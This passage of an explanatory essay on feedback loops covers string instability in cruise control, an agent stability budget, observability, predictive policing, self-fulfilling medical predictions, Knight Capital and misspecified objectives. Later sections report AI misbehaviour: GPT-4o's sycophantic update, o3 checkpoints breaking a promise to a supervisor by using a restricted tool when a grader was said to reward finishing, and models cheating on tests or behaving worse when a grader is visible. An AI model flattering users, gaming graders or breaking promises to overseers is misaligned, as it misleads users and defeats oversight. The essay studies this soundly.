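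In road tests, control loops that are stable individually have amplified errors when connected. Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed, and adjusts its own car's speed to keep a set gap. A line of such cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from one car to the next.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted an equation to each car's behavior and found all seven string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting. They then drove seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car, which slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front. By the last car, the 6 mph disturbance had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23%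 per car. That car's cruise control then switched off because the car had fallen below the system's minimum speed. The fitted equation underestimated the instability, predicting a disturbance of 21 mph.

The fitted sensor delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, but they can't fully explain the instability. The setting with the shortest delay was also unstable, and its fitted parameters imply instability even with no delay, because the car responded too gently for its gap. In *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review of such tests, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) explain that manufacturers favour comfort and smooth driving, which makes the systems slow to respond. In one simple model they analyse, a single car always settles behind a steady leader, but a line of cars is string stable only if the time gap is at least twice the response time. A gap of 1.5 seconds would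 require a response time of 0.75 seconds or less.

Other tests also found string instability. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test in Sweden in which cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react and showed clear signs of it, and a test in Hungary that confirmed the problem in ten cars. In a third test, seven cars drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. The effect of the gap setting is less clear. An analysis of a larger database found that long gaps promoted string stability, but Gunter and colleagues found that they usually only slowed the growth of disturbances. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) still describes commercial systems as not necessarily string stable.

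Gunter and colleagues caution that human drivers may amplify disturbances even more than cruise control does, so these results don't show that cruise control makes traffic worse than human drivers do. In a 2008 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam with no obstacle in their way.

Cars can also damp these waves. In a later experiment, 21 cars on a circular track developed stop-and-go waves, and traffic became noticeably smoother after one of them switched to a controller that kept a long gap. Radio links between cars help by reducing the delay, since they can signal that one car is braking before another could detect the change in speed. In a 2014 test, a line of four cars was string unstable with ordinary cruise control and string stable with the radio links. In a 2023 field test with 100 specially controlled cars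 in ordinary traffic, a controller trained by reinforcement learning improved the flow and reduced stop-and-go waves.

### A stability budget for agents

A cruise controller follows fixed rules, but an AI agent may change its parameters, its strategy, its tools and even its goals while it is running. Eslami and Yu analyse how these changes combine. They begin with the rate γ at which errors would shrink if the agent changed nothing and acted without delay. Every change and every delay uses up part of that rate, and the loop is stable if

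γ > L_θ·ρ + L_d·η + β·τ + ln ν_s / T_s + ln ν_c / T_c

The first loss of stability comes from adaptation. The agent adjusts its parameters at a speed of at most ρ, and L_θ measures how much those adjustments disturb the loop. The second loss has the same form and comes from changes to goals and other parts of the design, which happen at a speed of at most η. The third comes from delay. Here τ is the total time the agent spends computing, adapting, waiting for tools, choosing a strategy, rearranging its components and revising its goals, and the constant β converts this time into a loss of stability.

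The last two terms account for sudden changes. The first is for strategy switches. Each switch can multiply the measure of error by up to ν_s, and the average time between switches is T_s. The second is the equivalent term for reconfiguration, in which the agent changes how its components are connected, for example by inserting a planning tool.

Switching between strategies can destabilise a loop even if every strategy is stable, because an error can grow before it shrinks. An agent that switches too soon may go through the growing phase repeatedly. In Eslami and Yu's simulation of two stable strategies, a switch could multiply the error measure by 2.2, and the measure decayed at a rate γ of 0.609 per second. Shrinking by a factor of 2.2 at that rate takes 1.30 seconds, which is the predicted minimum average time between switches. They report an observed boundary of about 1.2 seconds, but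 a caption in the same paper gives about 1.35. If the boundary was 1.35 seconds, some runs would have been unstable even though the formula predicted stability. This is possible because they estimated the constants and did not prove them.

Another simulation combined adaptation, delay and switching. It counted each switch as a reconfiguration, so one term covers both switching and reconfiguration. It left out the penalty for changing goals.

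| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Available rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Balance | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The unstable run is an easy case because adaptation alone uses more than four times the available rate. The budget is more useful when each effect looks small enough on its own. With the same constants, doubling the stable run's adaptation speed to 0.3 would use 0.240, and increasing its delay from 0.03 to 0.1 seconds would use 0.250. With switching unchanged at 0.197, the total would be 0.687, which exceeds the available 0.609 even though each effect is well below it.

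The agent's designers can limit switching with hysteresis, which means setting different thresholds for switching one way and switching back. For example, a thermostat might turn the boiler on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the temperature can't change by more than 4 degrees an hour, at least half an hour passes between switches. Eslami and Yu prove a similar minimum for an agent that chooses between two strategies by a score. If the agent switches only when the score rises above h or falls below −h, and the score changes at a rate of at most M, the time between switches is at least 2h/M. A faster-moving score therefore needs a wider band to guarantee the same minimum time. Minimum waiting times also damp other feedback loops, including those in markets with trading pauses.

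Eslami and Yu's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that exceeds the budget may still be stable. The condition covers only a single agent. With several, one might control the speed of adaptation and another the switching, so neither could check the total alone. The analysis also assumes that the agent correctly understands the instructions and messages it receives. The biggest practical obstacle is that no one has measured the constants for language models. Eslami and Yu leave a method for estimating them to future work. Until someone develops one, the budget shows which changes draw on the same margin but not how much of it a real agent has left.

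## Observability: what a loop cannot see about itself

A correction can act only on errors that affect some measurement. In the earlier examples, the recommender's developers had a survey that measured the right error, although the results arrived late. In other loops, an error can grow without changing any number that people monitor, or the system's own outputs can distort the measurements.

A system is observable if its measured outputs and known inputs are enough to work out its state. Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960, according to the IEEE. Dahleh and colleagues call a state unobservable if a system that starts there gives exactly the same outputs as one that starts at zero, whatever the inputs. An unobservable error therefore produces the same outputs as no error.

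### A hidden variable

Suppose a hospital uses software that drafts patients' notes from earlier notes. The hospital measures m, the number of minutes over target that doctors spend on each note, and this excess halves every month. It doesn't measure h, the number of wrong entries in its records. That number grows by 10% a month because the software copies old mistakes into new notes.

m(n+1) = 0.5 · m(n)

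h(n+1) = 1.1 · h(n)

If m starts at 8 minutes, it falls below one second within ten months. If h starts at 10 entries, it reaches about 1,174 after 50 months, but the loop would look settled on the hospital's charts.

Engineers can test whether a linear system's readings are enough to work out its starting state. They take as many successive readings as there are state variables and write each one as a formula in the unknown starting values. If the formulas are independent, engineers can solve for those values. In matrix form, the state changes as x(n+1) = A · x(n) and the readings are y(n) = C · x(n). Glad (2014), in *Dynamic Systems 2014, Lecture 2*, stacks C, CA, CA² and so on into one matrix and checks that it has full rank, meaning as many independent rows as there are state variables.

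The hospital has two state variables. Its first reading is m(0) and its second is 0.5 · m(0), which adds no new information. The observability matrix therefore has rank 1 instead of 2, and further readings wouldn't raise it.

Now suppose every wrong entry adds 0.001 minutes to the next month's excess. The second reading becomes 0.5 · m(0) + 0.001 · h(0), so the system passes the rank test, and the hospital could calculate h as 1,000 · (m(n+1) − 0.5 · m(n)). But a measurement error of 0.1 minutes in the later reading would shift the result by 100 entries, and only about 98 entries are wrong after two years. The test ignores noise, so a system can pass it even when its state can't be estimated accurately in practice.

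Hidden errors matter less if they fade on their own. Engineers call a system detectable if every unobservable part of its state dies out over time. The wrong entries persist, so this loop isn't detectable.

### Transparency and logs

Observability is different from transparency about a model's internals. Someone who could read every parameter of the note-drafting model still wouldn't know how many of the hospital's records were wrong. The hospital could estimate that number without understanding the model, by having staff check a random sample of entries against the original test results.

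In software engineering, "observability" often means detailed logs of what a program did. Such logs help only if they record something that depends on the hidden variable, which timing the doctors every second would not do. Pagan and colleagues similarly point out that when people stop using a speech recogniser that handles their accents badly, its developers may not notice, because all the new recordings come from people who still use it.

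*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) describes AI governance as a control loop in which monitoring serves as what engineers call an observer, a program that estimates the system's state from measurements. One example is a hospital triage system with a limit on how much the rate of missed cases may differ between groups. But to count missed cases, the hospital has to find out which of the people it classed as low-risk were ill, and it may never test them.

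### Patrols that record crime where they go

In the predictive policing loop described earlier, officers can discover crimes only where the forecasts send them.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this loop with an urn. One officer covers two districts, and the urn contains a red ball for every crime on record in district A and a black ball for every one in district B. Each day goes as follows:

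1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching district, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. Oakland's two areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If their true rates were equal, an urn that started with those numbers would stay close to 62% rather than move to 50%, because the loop gain is 1.

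If the districts' crime rates differ at all, every patrol eventually goes to the district with the higher rate. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second district should get 52% of the patrols to match its share of crime, but in the urn model its share of patrols converges to 100%. A patrol there is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes future patrols there more likely.

This runaway can be extremely slow. With these rates, the second district's records would have to grow about 100 billion-fold before an even split became ten to one. Larger differences between the rates speed it up, and so does forgetting old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% daily chance of disappearing. Over 1,000 days, the busier area's share approached 100%, although it had 56.7% of the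 estimated crime.

Reports from residents restrain the loop because they don't depend on where the officer went. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of the patrols in the long run. The researchers emphasize that reports can't remove the error entirely, but a stable error of three percentage points is much less serious than runaway feedback.

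The correction discards some of the discovered crimes. After an officer discovers a crime, the program draws a second ball from the urn and adds a ball for the officer's district only if the second ball has the other district's colour. If 90% of patrols go to district A, the program discards 90% of A's discoveries and 10% of B's. Let x be A's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the two districts' crime rates. The chance of adding a ball each day is x · λ_A · (1−x) for A and (1−x) · λ_B · x for B. Both contain the factor x(1−x), so the urn gains balls in proportion to the true crime rates. A program could also keep every record but give less weight to records from districts that officers visit more often.

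The researchers also tried the correction on the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sells such software. The algorithm fits a statistical model to past crimes, so this case does involve machine learning, though of a simple kind. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected forecasts swung widely and didn't converge to the right ratio, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it.

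At a 90–10 split with equal crime rates, the correction discards 82% of the discoveries. It also can't recover anything about a district that officers never visit, and it assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate in the districts they do visit. If they search harder in one district than in another, the correction does not remove the resulting bias.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for such bias in Oakland's police records. They estimated drug use across the city by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated use was fairly even, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. They then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people,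 although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

A simulation of predictive policing added feedback by increasing recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and including the extra crimes in the next day's data. The forecasts for targeted areas exceeded those for other areas by a growing margin. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra records, not how many extra crimes real patrols would find.

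PredPol responded, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it doesn't forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum explained that she and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare police records with an independent survey. She added, correctly, that the feedback result doesn't depend on their estimates of drug use. The result does require patrols to find extra crime, which is less of a concern for offences that victims usually report.

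### Predictions that look accurate while doing harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in medicine. In its hypothetical example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. It decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

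This affects the model's apparent accuracy. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| Policy | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

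The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

A beneficial model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. If doctors treat the high-risk group and reduce its heart attacks to 25, they prevent 15 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.54. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

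Calibration is more informative here. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of surviving, 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example only 20% survive, so a calibration check would reveal that something had changed. The heart attack model would also fail the check, however, so failure doesn't show whether the change was good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays calibrated after deployment, it was useless for treatment decisions, because either no treatment changed or the changes had no effect. Their proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The evidence is limited to these proofs and simulations, with no data from real hospitals.

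Doctors following a simple scoring rule could get the same result without machine learning. Retraining a model can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives another hypothetical case, in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients don't get it, and they die. A model retrained on those deaths predicts 0% survival. ECMO may meanwhile improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital's records can't show this because none of them receives it.

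A prediction can also hide information without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which a prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death looks the same in the record as one that treatment would have prevented.

### The router that lost its share count

The 2012 loss at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, involved automation but no machine learning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. An old routine in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. The count closed the loop, because past trades determined whether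 the router sent more orders.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code. Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete after that change, and Knight didn't retest it. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so on August 1 orders with that flag started the old routine on the eighth server.

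A server in Knight Capital's order router kept sending orders however many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. The state of the orders was therefore observable from Knight's data as a whole but not from the data the router received. In this respect the router ran in open loop, and its errors added up without needing to amplify one another.

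Knight's staff also couldn't see the problem clearly. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool lagged in heavy trading, didn't display the relevant limits and couldn't stop orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

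The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have taken little effort and would have shown millions of orders going out against 212 coming in.

### Independent measurements and their price

Random sampling restores information because chance, not the system's output, determines what is measured. If the hospital with the note-drafting software has 100,000 entries on file, a monthly check of 500 random entries would find about six errors in month 50. At the month 24 error rate, with 98 entries wrong, it would find one error every two months on average. Finding rare errors requires large samples, which the hospital has to pay someone to check.

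In the policing model, an officer who went to a random district each day would eventually learn the true crime rates, but some patrols would go to districts with lower forecast crime rates. Distinguishing a district with a 10% crime rate from one with a 20% rate with reasonable confidence would take about 200 random patrols. Distinguishing 10% from 11% would take about 15,000, or 41 years of daily patrols by a single officer. Small differences also matter less, though, when deciding where to send officers.

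A survey can provide independent data without changing any patrols. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that a national survey may not match local drug use perfectly and that some people conceal their use. They found no representative local data on crime as a whole, so this remedy is limited to offences that someone other than the police measures.

In medicine, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This measures the harm or benefit directly, regardless of how the AUC changes. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are often expensive, hard to organize or unethical, and can take several years. By the time a trial ends, the patients and treatments may have changed so much that the model is out of date.

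*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which is easier but leaves less data to learn from. The paper also suggests using cases in which doctors treated patients despite a poor prognosis, but those doctors may have seen signs of hope that the records don't mention. Researchers who can't randomize sometimes estimate the strength of feedback from successive versions of a model, or try to infer causes from chat logs. Both methods also need assumptions that the data alone can't confirm.

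## Misspecified objectives: a steady loop aimed at the wrong target

A loop can measure promptly and settle quickly but still do harm if its objective is misspecified, meaning that the target it measures differs from what the designers or users want. The damage can look like a runaway error, since in both cases results get worse as the system keeps working. But unlike a runaway system, one with a misspecified objective approaches its target and stays there. Lowering the loop gain can stop a runaway, but fixing a misspecified objective requires changing the target.

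### A thermostat that reads two degrees low

Suppose a room would sit exactly at its target temperature without any correction. A thermostat adds k degrees of warming for every degree by which the room appears too cold, and its sensor reads 2 degrees low. If the room is x degrees above the target, it appears to be 2 − x degrees too cold. It therefore settles where x = k · (2 − x), which gives

x = 2k/(1+k)

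| k | Room is above target by | Display is below target by | What is left of a draught that would cool the room by 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

By the usual tests, stronger control improves this loop. If the room responds gradually and the sensor has no delay, the loop is stable for every positive k, and it settles faster as k rises. Draughts also have less effect, and the displayed temperature gets closer to the target, but the room's actual temperature moves further from it.

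The feedback multiplies outside disturbances by 1/(1+k) and sensor errors by k/(1+k). These two factors add up to 1, so a controller that suppresses draughts better must pass on more of the sensor's error. But it never amplifies that error, so the room can't end up more than 2 degrees too warm, however large k is.

A draught can hide the fault while control is weak. With the window open and control of strength k, the room ends up (2k − 5)/(1+k) degrees above its target. It is 1.5 degrees too cold at k = 1, exactly right at k = 2.5, and 1.3 degrees too warm at k = 9. Someone who judged the thermostat by comfort would see stronger control help up to k = 2.5 and hurt beyond it.

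### A side effect that earns a little reward

Something similar happens when developers repeatedly train an AI model to raise a score. Suppose the score for a chatbot's answers is their quality plus 0.1 times their flattery, because raters slightly favor flattering answers. Quality starts 10 points below its maximum. Each round of training either halves the remaining shortfall in quality or adds one unit of flattery, whichever raises the score more.

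The first six rounds go to quality, with gains of 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.31 and 0.16. A seventh round spent on quality would add only 0.08, less than the 0.1 from flattery, so every round from the seventh on goes to flattery. Between rounds 6 and 20 the score rises from 9.84 to 11.24. If each unit of flattery really lowers the answers' true value to users by 0.2 points, that value falls from 9.84 to 7.04 over the same rounds.

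Halving the reward for flattery delays the shift by only one round. Any positive reward eventually produces the shift, unless flattery has its own limit. The developers could stop at round 6, but they would need a separate measurement of true value to know when to stop.

All 20 rounds could happen before release with a fixed scoring rule. The chatbot's answers would then change neither the users nor the rule, so this would be optimisation without a closed loop through the outside world. The loop would close if the developers released the chatbot, collected users' ratings of its answers and trained the next version on them.

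### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained on such ratings when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

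A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal subtracts 0.15 points for each unit of flattery and user ratings add 0.1. Flattery then loses 0.05 points overall, and training removes it. If other changes halve the influence of the primary signal, flattery gains 0.025 points and training adds it. OpenAI gave no numbers for the real signals. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave the simpler explanation that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It described the explanation in its later account as an early assessment.

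Before release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed data showed no cause for concern, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it shared much of the training signal's bias and was unlikely to reveal it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and launched the model.

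The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, staff quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back overnight and that paying users were due to follow later on April 29. The episode lasted about five days, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

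This was a closed loop, because users' ratings of ChatGPT's earlier answers helped to determine its later ones. OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days, so the episode doesn't show whether sycophancy would have kept growing over several rounds of ratings and retraining. Users' ratings had contributed to the fault, but their complaints and the company's monitoring then acted as negative feedback and led to a correction.

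OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models earlier, and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may be a better target, but it takes longer to measure, so corrections based on it will rely on older information.

### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media platforms have a similar problem with ranking. Engagement-based ranking first shows users the posts they seem most likely to click, like, share or answer. Their reactions become data for later rankings, forming a continuous closed loop.

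*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is a preregistered audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm. It compared the posts the algorithm selected with those users would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them.

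The comparison isolates the effect of the ranking, since the baseline has no engagement target. But a single audit can't show whether the share of hostile content was growing.

Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking that targeted what users said they wanted to see. It reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have amplified posts that agreed with users' existing views.

People's choices are evidence of what they want, and may be better evidence than their survey answers. A user who tells a researcher that angry political posts are unpleasant may still find them informative, or may be giving the answer that seems respectable. A platform that overrides clicks in favour of its own idea of a good feed also takes a decision away from its users. Even after its experience with GPT-4o, OpenAI maintained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

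But a click shows only which of the posts on the screen a person chose at that moment, not whether they would choose a feed full of similar posts. People can also like something that serves them badly. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, including when those actions involved deception or illegality. Users preferred and trusted the sycophantic answers, although such answers can distort their judgement.

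Choices also become weaker evidence as a system gets better at influencing them. In the flattery example, the score tracked quality closely for six rounds and then rose while the true value fell. A developer who checked the score against quality early on would have had good reason to trust it.

None of this proves that stated preferences are right whenever they conflict with clicks. At least one of the two measures must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. To find out, a platform would need another measurement, such as asking people a month later whether they regret the time they spent there.

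### Habits that training spreads without rewarding them

A model can also pick up a harmful habit when its score measures exactly what the developers want. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, analyse how reinforcement learning changes the average level of any trait in a model's answers. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the way of scoring the trait stays fixed, the average changes by

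ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if training tends to favour answers with more of the trait. A more general version, the Price equation, describes natural selection in biology. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are flattering, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.04 and of all others by 0.99. The share of flattering answers rises to 20.8%. The share rises as long as flattering answers get higher rewards than the others, even if the reward isn't defined in terms of flattery.

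Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's hint, and the model earned a reward only for a correct answer. The researchers varied how often the hints were right. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test, probably because copying a hint that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing among four options. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change.

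The same process can remove a trait. In a simpler simulation, where the researchers could calculate every probability exactly, traits became more common if they went with better answers and rarer if they went with worse ones.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for the speed of such changes. If a behavior appears in a fraction π of a model's answers and those answers score Ā above average, each batch of training strengthens it by an amount proportional to π · Ā. With the constant fitted on a single run, the rule's predictions for how much each part of the reward would improve correlated at 0.79 with the actual improvements across 318 runs. Because of the factor π, a behavior strengthens faster as it becomes more common, which is positive feedback within training. The growth levels off when nearly every answer shows the behavior, since those answers can no longer score above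 average.

### Models that side with their grader

A more general habit is to work out what the grader rewards. In reinforcement learning, a grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

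Researchers took saved checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a capable model might have recognised the test if the prompt had stated the grader's preference, though that would have been simpler.

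Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. So the documents that said the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, but apparently because of what the grader would reward. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, and the researchers suspect this was because all of them drew attention to honesty.

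In 14 tests of harmless coding-style choices, the checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between the preferences of users and the leadership, with no grader involved, the checkpoints' tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little.

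Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time. They also applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. That model's average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted much less. The findings apply to the situations tested, mostly coding, and the researchers can't rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side.

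These experiments concern optimisation before release. The grader stayed the same while the model changed, and no deployed output came back as input. However, a loop could form through the developers. If they see misbehaviour and train against it, the model may learn only what the grader checks. Test results would then improve while the tendency to misbehave remained, making that tendency unobservable in the sense of the previous section.

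Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses why such traits spread. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for separately measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that the framework held up in tests across different training set-ups and models.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick for one kind of task improves only with practice on similar tasks, but thinking about the grader could help on every task, so it might improve with practice on all of them. With enough variety, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills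 do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker with that task, which its author calls probably unrealistic. One reader objected that the model ignores the effort the extra reasoning takes. If a reward-seeker still needs all the ordinary skills, training might do better to improve those skills directly.

How far the habit spreads beyond graded tasks matters as much as how fast it grows. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. This version cheated readily on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it would do such things when the prompt said it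 would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behavior in others. OpenAI researchers mixed a small share of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's report, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy and cheating. Training on health data alone also improved results in other areas. The trained model also resisted hostile prompts and harmful retraining better than the original did. This resistance is harder to explain as the model merely getting better at pleasing graders, which might account for some of the benchmark gains.

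## Retraining on a world the model has changed

A retrained model can change its data again, so each new version may have to account for the effects of the last one. Researchers in performative prediction study whether this repeated retraining converges, and to what model.

The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Suppose a forecast and its outcome both lie between 0 and 1, like a candidate's share of the vote, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet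 the diagonal somewhere. A forecast at that point comes true even when published. This proves that such a forecast exists, but not that a forecaster will reach it by repeated revision.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the founding paper from which the survey takes its title, brought the idea into machine learning. They represent the model's influence by a distribution map, which assigns to each model θ the distribution of data D(θ) that will arise once that model is in use. Repeated retraining fits each model to the data its predecessor produced:

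θ(n+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(n))

The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is at least as low as any other model's loss would be on the data that model would produce.

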